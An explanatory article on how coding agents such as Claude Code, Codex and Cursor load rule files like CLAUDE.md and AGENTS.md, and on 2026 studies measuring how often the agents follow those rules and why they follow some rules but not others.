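Cursor describes merging all the applicable rules, so the model receives both instructions even when one is meant to override the other. The instructions are ordinary sentences, and simple code can't detect that "format with Prettier" conflicts with "format with Biome". The model has to identify the conflict and resolve it.

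Some vendors promise no order of precedence among rule files. GitHub says that Copilot's command-line agent combines the files and removes identical copies, but has no general order. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that project rules had higher priority than a user's personal rules because they loaded later, but by late November its documentation said that neither overrides the other and that Claude may follow either one. It takes experiments to find out which rules an agent tends to follow in practice.

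A tool's code can settle precedence between whole files by leaving one out. By default, Claude Code skips AGENTS.md when there is a CLAUDE.md, so the model never has to resolve conflicts between them.

### One repository, three agents

Consider a small repository with three sources of rules:

```
AGENTS.md                  Install packages with pnpm, not npm.
packages/api/AGENTS.md     Return every error as JSON.
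.cursor/rules/api.mdc      Use named exports.
                           (globs: packages/api/**/*.ts)
packages/api/orders.ts     the file to edit
```

A developer opens the top folder and asks an agent to fix a bug in orders.ts. There is no CLAUDE.md anywhere, and every setting has its default value. According to the documentation above, the agents receive these rules:

| Rule | Cursor (August 2026) | Claude Code (November 2026) | Codex (2026) |
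|---|---|---|---|
| Use pnpm | From the start | From the start | From the start |
| Return errors as JSON | When it works with files in packages/api | When it opens a file in packages/api | Not loaded |
| Use named exports | When orders.ts is in the context | Not loaded | Not loaded |

Only Cursor loads all three kinds of rule file. Claude Code and Codex don't load rules from .cursor/rules, although Claude Code's `/init` command can copy relevant parts of them into a new CLAUDE.md.

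Neither rule was in Codex's context, so it isn't disobeying them if it writes a default export and returns an error as plain text. It may still follow both conventions by imitating the surrounding code. A reviewer who sees only the finished change can't tell whether the agent followed a rule, copied existing code or never had the rule.

If the developer starts Codex in packages/api instead, it also receives the rule about JSON errors. If a colleague adds a one-line CLAUDE.md to the top folder, Claude Code stops loading both AGENTS.md files and loses the pnpm and JSON rules.

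The agent can also miss a rule when it creates a new file. Claude Code loads a nested AGENTS.md only when the agent opens a file in that folder with its reading tool. If the agent writes packages/api/refunds.ts without first reading anything else there, it may write the whole file without seeing the JSON rule. A nested CLAUDE.md also loads when the agent writes a file in its folder.

### What survives when a session is summarised

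An agent can fill its context in a long session. The harness then compacts the conversation, replacing it with a shorter version. Claude Code does this automatically as it approaches the limit, and users can trigger it earlier with `/compact`.

How compaction affects a rule depends on how the rule entered the context. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the top-level CLAUDE.md and any files in .claude/rules that have no path pattern, and restores their full text. Nested files and path-scoped rules become part of the conversation history, and Anthropic says that compaction summarises them with everything else. They return in full only when the agent next uses a file that triggers them. An instruction the user typed in the chat survives only as far as the summary preserves it.

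Suppose the team in the example repository has renamed its rule files to CLAUDE.md. After compaction, Claude Code still has the pnpm rule but may have only a summary of the JSON rule, or none of it. Opening orders.ts again reloads the JSON rule. Losing a rule matters more when it covers commands, because an agent can run a script that affects packages/api without opening any file there. If a rule must persist through compaction, Anthropic advises moving it to the top-level file or removing its path pattern.

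According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (June 2026), the harness reads the top-level CLAUDE.md once and keeps that copy until compaction. A developer who corrects the file mid-session may therefore need to start a new session for the correction to take effect.

Codex also compacts conversations automatically. At first, the model wrote a summary that replaced the earlier conversation. By January 2026, Codex used a special function of OpenAI's API, which returns a shorter list of messages and an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's understanding of the conversation. Bolin doesn't say whether Codex adds the original text of AGENTS.md back afterwards.

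### How a rule silently fails to load

A harness usually can't detect when a rule is missing by mistake. Many folders have no rule file, and most path-scoped rules are irrelevant to most tasks, so finding no rule is normal and produces no error.

When a rule file doesn't load, it often has the wrong name or is in the wrong place. Cursor expects .mdc files in .cursor/rules and ignores plain .md files there, while Claude Code uses .md files in .claude/rules. An api.md file copied from Claude Code's folder to Cursor's therefore has no effect. Users can also give Claude Code access to a folder outside the project, but by default it doesn't load the CLAUDE.md there.

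Errors in the settings can stop a rule from loading or make it load too often. A Cursor rule with no description, no pattern and `alwaysApply` turned off loads only when a user mentions it by name. In `.claude/rules`, Claude Code recognises only the `paths` setting and ignores any other without an error. A rule copied from Cursor with its pattern under `globs` would therefore load in every session.

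Claude Code treats CLAUDE.local.md, a developer's personal rule file, as a CLAUDE.md when it decides whether to read AGENTS.md. If a developer in an AGENTS.md project creates a CLAUDE.local.md with a few private notes, Claude Code stops reading the shared rules for that developer alone. A setting makes Claude Code read both files.

Imports and links have their own problems:

- Claude Code doesn't import a path inside backticks or quotation marks, and it stops reading an unescaped path at the first space.
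- It asks for approval before a project file imports something from outside the working folder. If the user declines, the import stays off and the question doesn't appear again.
- Some teams make CLAUDE.md a symbolic link, a file that only points to AGENTS.md. On Windows, Git can turn that link into a one-line text file, leaving the agent with a file name instead of the rules.

Coding agents can cut off part of a rule file that exceeds their size limit. Vaughan wrote in March 2026 that Codex did this without warning, and that users then tended to blame the model. A later version may have added a warning. Claude Code warns about long files at startup, and when it shortens a nested file, it adds a note at the end to inform the model that more text exists.

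Helper agents may start without the rules. Claude Code can hand part of a task to a subagent, which works in its own context and reports back. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* (November 2026 version) says that most subagents load the same CLAUDE.md files as the main conversation. Explore, which searches the code, and Plan, which gathers information for a plan, skip these files to save time and money. Developers can set their own subagents to skip them too, although the organisation's managed rules normally still load.

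Explore and Plan lack Claude Code's tools for writing and editing files, so they are unlikely to break a rule like "Never edit files in db/migrations" themselves. But Plan could recommend a new library without knowing that a maintainer has to approve it. The main agent still has that rule and may catch the problem. A rule about where to search, such as "Ignore the old code in legacy/", is more likely to be broken, because Explore does the searching.

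### How to see what was loaded

When an agent breaks a rule, it helps to check first whether the rule was in its context, because rewording the rule has no effect if the harness never loaded the file.

In Claude Code, `/context all` lists the rule files loaded at launch under the heading "Memory files". Nested files don't appear there. When one enters the session, the terminal shows a line beginning "Loaded", with the file's path. For a complete record, developers can set up a hook on the `InstructionsLoaded` event to log each file, when it loaded and why. This is the best way to check path-scoped rules, since they can load at any point in a session.

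Gemini CLI makes the check easier with its `/memory show` command, which prints the full combined text. The bottom of the screen also shows how many files have loaded. After editing a file, the user can run `/memory reload` to make the harness search again.

Cursor's Customize panel lists all rules and their status, so a user can spot a rule with the wrong type there. A rule that is switched on may still not have matched any file in a particular chat, in which case the user has to compare its pattern with the files the agent opened. In Copilot's command-line agent, the `/instructions` command can switch individual files off, so a user can check there whether someone has disabled the missing file.

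A developer using Codex can roughly check whether any rules were cut off by adding up the sizes of the personal file and the rule files from the top folder down to the folder where the session started. If the total is over 32,768 bytes and nobody has raised the limit, the end of the last file is probably missing.

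## How often do agents follow the rules?

In two large studies from late 2026, coding agents given a rule file followed roughly 60 to 67% of the rules that applied to their work. Other tests have produced higher figures, such as the 72 to 86% that *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) measured across 12 models. The rate depends heavily on which rules researchers choose and how they check whether agents followed them. Averages can also be misleading, because in real projects agents tended to follow a given rule either every time or never.

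### How researchers measure compliance

A compliance rate is the number of times an agent followed a rule divided by the number of times the rule applied. To measure it, researchers choose rules they can check, decide which tasks each rule applies to, and inspect the agent's work.

Suppose an agent is given the rule "Use named exports" from the five-line example and makes ten commits. Four change only documentation, so the rule doesn't apply to them. Five of the other six use named exports, so the compliance rate is 5/6, or 83%. A script that only searches for default exports would wrongly count the four documentation commits as successes, because they contain none, and report 9/10, or 90%.

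A study based only on commits, without the log of the agent's commands, must leave out rules such as "Run the tests before saying a task is done".

The reported compliance rate also depends on the method of averaging. Suppose an agent follows the pnpm rule the one time it applies and breaks the test rule all nine times it applies. The average of the two rules' compliance rates is 50%, but the agent complied only one time in ten.

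A rule can have a high compliance rate without having any effect. An agent that would have used named exports anyway gets a perfect score on a rule that requires them. To measure the rule's effect, researchers have to run the same task without it, and neither of the two large studies did exactly that.

### Agents' commits in real projects

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared rule files on GitHub with the commits that agents made while those files were in force. The rule files came from the collection assembled by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, and the commits came from AIDev, the dataset of pull requests by coding agents. The researchers treated each distinct version of a rule file as a snapshot and matched it to the commits made under it. This gave them 621 snapshots and 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 repositories.

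The commits in the AIDev dataset show how agents behaved in 2025, so these agents are fairly old. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) describes a first version of the dataset that ends on 22 June 2025. A later version runs until November 2025, according to *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026).

A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the snapshots, but Voria and colleagues could evaluate only 2,053 of them.

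| Requirement, added to those above it | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Candidate instruction | 14,902 |
| The file states it explicitly | 10,324 |
| It describes a concrete action | 8,726 |
| A commit can show whether the agent complied | 6,552 |
| The researchers obtained an acceptable checking script | 4,123 |
| It applied to at least one commit | 2,053 |

The result covers 13.8% of the candidates, and those aren't a random sample. Instructions about building and running the software made up 8.8% of the explicit, concrete instructions, but only 2.9% of those that could be checked from a commit, because the changed files don't show whether the agent followed an instruction like "Run the linter". Only 18 security rules reached the final stage.

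For each rule, a language model wrote ten candidate checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair obeying the rule and the other breaking it. The researchers accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and another script gave the same result on enough of the pairs. They also used the invented commits to decide which real commits a rule applied to. If the invented commits contained Python files, for example, the rule applied to every real commit that touched a Python file.

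The accepted scripts made 18,594 checks. Voria and colleagues calculated a compliance rate for each rule and then averaged the rates, so a rule with one applicable commit counted as much as a rule with a hundred. The mean compliance rate was 59.8%. Agents followed 54.4% of the rules in every applicable commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some.

The researchers repeated their comparisons using only rules with at least three applicable commits, then only those with at least five. Agents still followed rules about implementation details, such as code conventions, more often than rules about testing, and this was the only difference between subjects that remained statistically significant. In the full sample, the mean rates were 63.6% and 49.2%. Rules about the development process, such as how to name branches, had a mean of 34.0%, but just seven of those 50 rules had five or more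 applicable commits, too few to confirm the gap.

Copilot's lead over Claude Code was the only difference between agents that passed the same test, with means of 66.0% and 52.2% in the full sample. Codex's mean was 51.2%, but it was based on far fewer rules. Copilot's lead may not be due to Copilot itself, because the projects that used it also had different rules, languages and code.

### How reliable is the 59.8%?

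Many of the rates for individual rules are based on very few commits. The median rule applied to three commits, and 540 rules applied to only one, so their rates could only be 0% or 100%.

Even among the 819 rules with at least five applicable commits, 86.2% were followed in either all of those commits or none. If agents had an independent 60% chance of following each rule in each commit, at most 9% of those rules would have shown this pattern (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.09).

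The checking scripts are a bigger problem. One of the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented their rule. The most common error was treating an example as a requirement. For a rule to name test files after the module they test, "such as test_orders.py", a faulty script might require a file called test_orders.py. Such a script fails nearly every commit, so it can look as if agents never follow the rule. Some of the always-or-never pattern could therefore come from scripts that repeat the same mistake.

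Other errors make agents look more compliant than they were. When the researchers ran the accepted scripts on a commit with no relevant files, 62.3% reported compliance. The filter for applicable commits was supposed to prevent this, but it checked only file types. A rule about database code in Python could therefore be tested on a commit that changed an unrelated Python script, and a script that passes commits with no relevant code would count the rule as followed.

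The scripts also checked whole files, including code written before the agent's edits. An agent that fixed one line could fail because of an earlier violation, or pass because the surrounding code already complied.

The true average could be higher or lower than 59.8%, because some scripts are too lenient and others are too strict. Voria and colleagues call their figure for non-compliance a floor because lenient scripts can only hide violations, but that reasoning leaves out the strict ones. Elsewhere they write that they can't quantify the net effect.

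AIDev also doesn't include records of the agents' sessions, so nobody can check whether the harness loaded the rule file each time. Some rules may be counted as "never followed" because the agent didn't receive them.

### Project policies in SWE-CC

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) presents SWE-CC, a benchmark that tests whether agents follow the contribution policies of 12 open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library matplotlib. The researchers ran the agents themselves, so they had complete session records and knew which text each agent had read.

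Claude Opus 5 extracted 1,759 policies from these projects. Most came from documentation for human contributors, although three projects also had policies in files addressed to coding agents. The researchers kept the 823 mandatory policies that a program could check. For example, SymPy, a mathematics library, limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. Django requires that line to be in the past tense and end with a full stop, the opposite of the convention in most projects.

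Claude Opus 5 then wrote a checker for each policy. One part of the checker finds the cases the policy covers, such as every commit the agent made. The other part judges each case, and gives no verdict if the session record lacks the necessary evidence. Two software engineers independently reviewed 150 of the checkers. Based on their reviews, the researchers estimate that 87.2% of all the checkers are correct, compared with 71.3% in the study of GitHub commits. Most of the faulty checkers applied a policy too broadly.

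The agents worked on 500 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for coding agents. They had to fix the bug, commit the work and write a description for a pull request. The researchers combined four models with two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, and ran every combination in two settings:

- **Find the policies.** The prompt gave the web address of the project's guidelines and told the agent to read them before starting.
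- **One file.** The prompt told the agent to read and follow a Markdown file on its own machine that contained the extracted policies.

The table gives the compliance rate for each combination.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent, find | mini-SWE-agent, one file | OpenHands, find | OpenHands, one file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.8% | 67.6% | 55.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.9% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 66.8% |
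| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.3% | 67.7% | 63.8% | 71.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.9% | 56.9% | 57.2% | 62.4% |
| Average | 55.7% | 64.4% | 58.2% | 67.0% |

The one-file setting is much closer to a rule file, because the rules are short and in a single local document. But a harness loads a rule file automatically, whereas here the agent had to open the document. Agents did so in 91.6% of runs. The exception was Kimi K2.5 with mini-SWE-agent, which opened it in only 42.6% of runs and gained one percentage point. Automatic loading would probably have helped that agent. On the other hand, the prompt explicitly told the agent to follow the file, and developers who rely on a rule file usually don't type such a reminder.

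When agents had to find the policies, they seldom read them. They tried to fetch a policy document in 28.9% of runs and obtained policy text in only 12.6%. The "find" columns therefore mostly show how often agents comply without having read the rules, which is more than half the time. Supplying the file raised compliance by about nine points. For someone deciding whether to write a rule file, that increase is more informative than the 67%, since much of that compliance would have happened without the file.

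The gain varied greatly by subject. With OpenHands, compliance with policies on Git and commit messages rose from 63.4% to 90.1%. Compliance with policies on language and framework style rose only from 84.2% to 85.9%, because the models already wrote code in the expected style. Compliance with documentation policies barely rose, from 62.2% to 62.6%.

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tests policies on AI-assisted contributions separately. These policies had the lowest compliance rates, at 20.6% and 30.7%. Some of the failures are unavoidable because 18 of the 823 policies, mostly in this group, require a human to do something, such as certify that they have read and understood the change. An agent working alone can't comply with those policies.

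These policies also apply to nearly every task, so they produce about a fifth of all the verdicts in SWE-CC. Without them, the one-file averages would be about 74% for mini-SWE-agent and 76% for OpenHands, based on the results Dang and colleagues report for each subject. Another 304 policies did not apply in any of the 8,000 runs. Many concern work that fixing a bug doesn't involve, such as retiring an old function.

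The researchers give two figures for how often agents broke the policies when they had to find them. One is 43.1%. The other is 34.1%, from runs that fixed the bug, in which agents violated an average of 7.7 of the 22.6 policies that applied. The checkers gave no verdict on an average of about 3.7 policies per run, often because they needed test results that the record didn't contain. Most of the difference arises because the lower figure counts those policies as not violated, while the higher one leaves them out.

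Agents that fixed the bug did not necessarily follow the policies. In the "find" setting, agents fixed the bug in 74.6% to 94.4% of runs, depending on the model and harness. In one run, an agent's patch for Django passed every test but used `assertTrue` where Django's guidelines require `assertIs`, a violation that a team checking only test results would miss.

Reading the patch also misses some violations. In the runs that fixed the bug, 50.3% of the violations happened before the agent packaged its final commit, such as failing to run the test suite before committing. Only 73 of the 823 checkers read the record of the agent's actions, so a fairly small group of policies may account for a large share of the violations.

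### What happens when 20 rules apply at once

A developer usually wants the agent to follow every applicable rule, and a good average doesn't guarantee that. Suppose 20 rules apply to a task and the agent follows each of them 95% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it follows all 20 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The agent would follow every rule in about 36% of tasks. To do so in 95% of tasks, it would have to follow each rule about 99.7% of the time.

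The calculation assumes that every rule has the same chance of being followed in every task, and that one outcome doesn't help predict another. Without those assumptions, the same 95% average can produce almost any result.

| How the agent reaches an average of 95% | Tasks in which it follows all 20 rules |
|---|---|
| Each rule has a separate 95% chance in each task | 36% |
| It always follows 19 rules and never follows the other one | 0% |
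| It follows every rule in 19 tasks out of 20, and none in the remaining task | 95% |

The commits on GitHub look most like the second row, but with many more failures. In the data from Voria and colleagues, most rules have a compliance rate of 0% or 100%, so the outcomes aren't independent. Whether an agent follows a rule in one commit usually predicts whether it does in the others, and failures are largely concentrated in particular rules. Huang and colleagues similarly found that different models largely had trouble with the same rules.

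Failures can also cluster in particular tasks, as in the third row. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 217 coding tasks with an average of about 33 checks each. The checks covered system prompts, tool descriptions and user requests as well as rule files. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, passed 85.6% of individual checks and passed every check in 28.1% of tasks. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed all 33 checks in fewer than 1% of tasks. Some checks didn't apply in every task, which would raise that figure somewhat, but not to 28%, so the failures must have been concentrated in some tasks.

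Rules can also interfere with each other. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models between one and 20 instructions for writing a piece of advice. For about 12% of the pairs of instructions that could be satisfied together, a model followed both significantly less often than its success with each one separately would predict. One model, for example, never managed to both write "exactly 5 bullets" and include a section on assumptions.

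Adding instructions also made models less likely to follow each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 96% of instructions when it had one and 60% when it had 20, while GPT-5-mini fell from 96% to 20%. The researchers combined the instructions at random, so some contradicted each other, which a careful author would avoid, and they used ordinary writing prompts rather than coding sessions. Still, a rule that is followed 95% of the time when tested alone may be followed less often alongside 19 others. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that models also performed worse on code as they were given more style instructions, up to six at once.

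Because agents follow most rules either always or never, the average compliance rate is a poor guide to compliance on any particular task. If a file with 20 rules matched the proportions on GitHub, an agent would always follow about eleven of them, never follow seven or eight, and follow one or two some of the time. It would break no rules on a task that involved only the eleven it always follows, but on a task that involved all 20, it would break the same seven or eight every time.

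A developer who sees an agent use pnpm correctly ten times therefore has almost no reason to trust that it will follow the rule about migrations. Each rule needs its own check, but many of these checks can be short. If an agent never follows a rule, the first task the rule applies to will show that. Occasional failures are much harder to catch, since an agent that breaks a rule one time in 20 will still complete five tasks in a row without breaking it 77% of the time.

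Once a file's author knows which rules agents don't follow, it makes sense to work on those rules individually. Reorganising the whole file may achieve little. In an experiment with 1,650 Claude Code sessions, McMillan found no detectable effect of file structure on compliance, according to the summary in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026).

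## Why do agents follow some rules and not others?

The layout of a rule file seems to matter less than developers expect. Experiments have found that compliance varies more between tasks, between the start and end of a session, and between rules that match a model's default behaviour and rules that oppose it. Existing code strongly influences agents when no rule covers the point, but in tests they nearly always followed a clear written rule when the code contradicted it.

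### Length, position, splitting and contradiction

When an agent breaks a rule, developers often suspect that the file is too long, the rule is buried in the middle, or another file contradicts it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested these explanations in 1,650 Claude Code sessions by placing a single rule in different arrangements of a project's rule files.

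The rule told the agent to start every new or modified function (a block of code that does one job) with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. The comment doesn't affect the program, and a script can reliably detect it. Agents wrote it in none of the 1,669 functions they produced without a rule file. All the compliance in this experiment is therefore due to the rule, which isn't true of the compliance rates for real commits.

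Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a website template. McMillan ran each arrangement 50 times, with ten runs on each of five tasks. The table shows the share of functions that began with the comment.

| Feature | Versions compared | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
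| Splitting | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

The contradicting rule was in AGENTS.md and prohibited ordinary comments inside functions. CLAUDE.md imported that file, so the model received both instructions.

None of the four features had a statistically significant effect, but the experiment may have missed a real one.

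McMillan found positive evidence that file length and contradiction have no effect. The results were about 10 times as likely if length made no difference as if it did, and about 19 times as likely if contradiction made no difference. These ratios are called Bayes factors. The one for length tested for a steady rise or fall, so it is weaker evidence against a pattern in which medium-length files do best.

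The experiment did not detect an effect of position or splitting, but this doesn't show that there is none. Compliance was 5.9 points lower with the rule on the last line than on the second line, and 6.0 points lower with the extra files in subfolders. The margin of error is about six points on either side of each difference, so the true loss could be anywhere from about zero to 12 points. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out effects above about six points, although McMillan writes that it does.

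Another experiment also suggests that position matters little. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) varied the distance between an edit and the facts it depended on. Models used a fact as reliably when it was at the far end of a 128,000-character context as when it was right beside the edit. But the task required these facts, and an agent can more easily overlook a rule that the task doesn't depend on.

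### The advice to keep files short

Anthropic justifies its 200-line recommendation for CLAUDE.md by saying that longer files "reduce adherence". McMillan found no such decline between 25 and 500 lines.

Both could be right, because McMillan measured compliance with only one rule. A longer file in a real project usually contains more rules that apply to the same task, and Anand and Chattaraj found that models followed each instruction less often as the number of instructions grew. If that explains the difference, the number of applicable rules matters more than the file's length. A 500-line file is also small for current models. By McMillan's estimate, 250 lines are two or three thousand tokens, so 500 lines would use only about 3% of a 200,000-token context. The experiment doesn't show what happens with a file of 5,000 lines.

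Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company also removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This suggests that the newer models no longer needed most of those instructions to write good code, but it doesn't show that they followed the remaining ones more often.

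The evidence on contradictions is narrower than McMillan's Bayes factor suggests. The rule about `// @tracked` was specific and used the word "MUST", while the opposing rule was a general one about keeping functions clean, so an agent could reasonably treat the audit comment as an exception. It can't reconcile the rules that way if one file requires Prettier for formatting and another requires Biome. Anthropic reports in its post on context engineering that it found conflicting instructions in records of its staff's sessions. Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but it had to think more carefully first.

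### The task and the length of the session

The task affected compliance much more than the layout of the files did. In McMillan's main set of sessions, compliance ranged from 45.1% when the agent reworked a website's sidebar to 84.4% when it built a button. The sidebar was the only task that mainly involved changing existing code, which might explain the low rate, but one task isn't enough to tell.

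Compliance also fell as the agent wrote more code. On average, the odds that a function had the comment were about 5.6% lower for each function the agent had already written in the session.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A compliance rate of 90% means odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9. After ten more functions, the odds are:

9 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 5.06

Converting these odds back to a compliance rate gives 5.06/(1 + 5.06), or about 84%. The same decline in odds lowers compliance by more percentage points when compliance starts lower. Starting from 65%, which is close to the average in most of McMillan's arrangements, compliance would fall to about 51% after ten functions.

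McMillan noticed this pattern while analysing the data and hadn't planned to test for it, so it needs independent replication. The average also fell with Claude Opus 4.6 and in a second, larger project. But the decline varied a lot between the three tasks that involved more than one or two functions. The last column of the next table applies each task's rate of decline to a starting point of 90%.

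| Task | Functions per session | Change in odds per function | 90% becomes, after ten functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a login system | 16.0 | None detected | About 90% |
| Rework the sidebar | 17.5 | 4.5% lower | About 85% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 16.9% lower | About 59% |

The decline was also uneven. About two-thirds of sessions with a rule file had at least one function without the comment, and the first omission typically came at the fourth function. After that, agents still added the comment to 55% of the remaining functions.

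Compliance also depended on the kind of code. In the dashboard task, compliance in files for reusable page components fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, but it stayed high in files for whole pages and layouts. Session length alone can't explain that difference. The agents chose what to write and in which order, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of writing more code from that of writing different code.

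Agents sometimes broke the rule even when they were aware of it. In the 112 sessions where they explicitly mentioned the instruction, 28% of the functions still lacked the comment.

In each of McMillan's sessions, the user made one request and gave no further input. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer exchanges by giving 11 models a series of requests to build and extend a program. The 100 test conversations averaged seven turns, each consisting of a user's message and the agent's work on it. With Claude Code as the harness, every model followed fewer rules in later turns. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 82.4% in the first two turns to 76.2% in turns nine and ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.6% to 58.2%.

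Factors other than conversation length probably contributed to this decline. Each turn could introduce or change up to two rules, so the agent had more to keep track of as the conversation went on. Only some conversations lasted nine or ten turns, and those may also have been harder.

Models followed rules in a project's policy file, such as CLAUDE.md, more reliably over the conversation than rules in the user's messages. They had particular trouble when a user replaced an earlier rule with a new one. Wen and colleagues therefore suggest putting a rule in the file if it has to last through a long session.

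### Rules that oppose the model's default behaviour

To find out how much default behaviour inflates compliance rates, Huang and colleagues separately scored the rules that oppose it.

They ran tasks without the rule on nine models and recorded what each one did. If at least five behaved in the same way, that became the label for the default. This method settled the label for 287 of the 642 rules in their collection, and most of the other labels came from earlier judgements by the researchers. They then calculated "against-prior accuracy", or AP-Acc:

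AP-Acc = times the agent followed a rule that opposes the default ÷ times such a rule applied

Suppose a rule file requires named exports and pnpm, and the agent uses named exports by default but would normally choose npm. Each rule applies ten times, and the agent follows the exports rule nine times and the pnpm rule six times. Its overall accuracy is 15/20, or 75%. AP-Acc counts only the pnpm rule, so it is 6/10, or 60%.

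The main experiment covered 12 models, 60 coding tasks and 256 scored rules. The rules came from system prompts, descriptions of tools and other sources as well as rule files. Overall accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%, and AP-Acc from 66.1% to 78.6%. Every model did worse on the rules that opposed the default, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. These are five of the 12:

| Model | Overall accuracy | AP-Acc | Gap in points |
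|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |

Averaged across the 12 models, accuracy was about 78% on all rules and 72% on rules that oppose the default (AP-Acc). This gap of about 6 points understates the effect of defaults, because rules that oppose the default make up about half of the overall score. Accuracy on the remaining rules must have been about 84%, or about 12 points higher than on the rules that oppose the default.

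The existence of the gap is much more certain than its size. GPT-5.2 helped judge 86.8% of the results. When the researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 instead, the two judges agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 results on which both reached a clear verdict. But the gap also appeared for every model in the 5,013 results that software could check without a judge, where it averaged 13.1 points.

Agents' default behavior only partly explains which rules they follow. They followed most of the rules that opposed their defaults and broke about one in six of the rules that didn't.

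Agents failed to follow requirements and prohibitions at similar rates, but failed less often on preferences. They failed 23.8% of the time when a rule required an action or set a minimum, 20.8% when it prohibited an action or set a maximum, and 9.4% when it expressed a preference or gave permission. In longer conversations, prohibitions may become harder to follow than requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of general agents in which Qwen 3.5's compliance with one prohibition fell from 60% to 10% between turns 5 and 25, while the model always followed two requirements. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, followed almost every rule throughout.

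A rule's subject doesn't reliably predict whether agents will follow it. Numerical limits had the highest compliance rate of any subject in tests by Huang and colleagues, at 82.6%, but were among the hardest rules for the models Wen and colleagues tested.

### When instructions from different sources conflict

In a separate pilot, Huang and colleagues tested which source of instructions an agent follows when two sources conflict. They wrote four pairs of contradictory style rules and gave an agent one rule from each of two sources. They also swapped the rules between the sources so that a model's preference for one rule wouldn't distort the result. Nine older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, produced a clear winner in 889 runs.

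| Source of the instruction | Average rank (lower means it won more often) |
|---|---|
| System prompt | 2.22 |
| Project file, such as CLAUDE.md | 2.22 |
| User's message | 2.22 |
| Description of a tool | 3.78 |
| Description of a skill (reusable instructions for one kind of task) | 4.56 |

The user's message had no advantage over the project file, even though it comes later in the context and should override the file under the AGENTS.md convention. A developer who types a one-off exception may therefore need to say that it replaces the written rule.

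This tendency doesn't hold for every model. When analysed separately, only six of the nine models prioritised system prompts, project files and user messages over tool descriptions, and put skill descriptions last. The four conflicts were all about style, so the result may not apply to other rules, such as a prohibition on deleting files.

### When the existing code does the opposite

A repository is full of examples that an agent can copy. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much those examples influence agents and whether a written rule can override them.

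Researchers built a small web service for managing tasks and asked agents to add an endpoint, an address where the service answers one kind of request. The agent could write the endpoint in either of two ways and still pass the tests. For example, it could return a task's ID as the number `1` or as the text `"1"`. The researchers tested six such pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex.

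When there were no existing endpoints to copy, the four agents chose the same option for each pair in 359 of 360 runs. For example, they always returned IDs as numbers. The researchers then restored six endpoints that all used the opposite option, and the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. The prompt told them to follow the code's conventions but didn't name the option. So examples in the repository can override even a nearly universal default.

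Agents mostly copied closely related code. When the three task endpoints used one option and the three project endpoints used the other, agents almost always made the new task endpoint match the existing task endpoints.

The researchers next asked for an option that none of the existing code used. They tested Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol on two of the pairs, with these results:

| Guidance in the task description | Runs that used the requested option and passed the tests |
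|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

In a further experiment, Zhu and colleagues put the written rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness loaded automatically. The agents succeeded in all 60 runs. The researchers also tested one rule in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. It required the agent to wrap an endpoint's reply in an outer `data` field, although related endpoints didn't do so. The agents succeeded in 0 of 120 runs without the rule and 117 of 120 with it. All three failures were by Sonnet 4.6, which ignored the rule in two runs and followed it but failed a test in the third.

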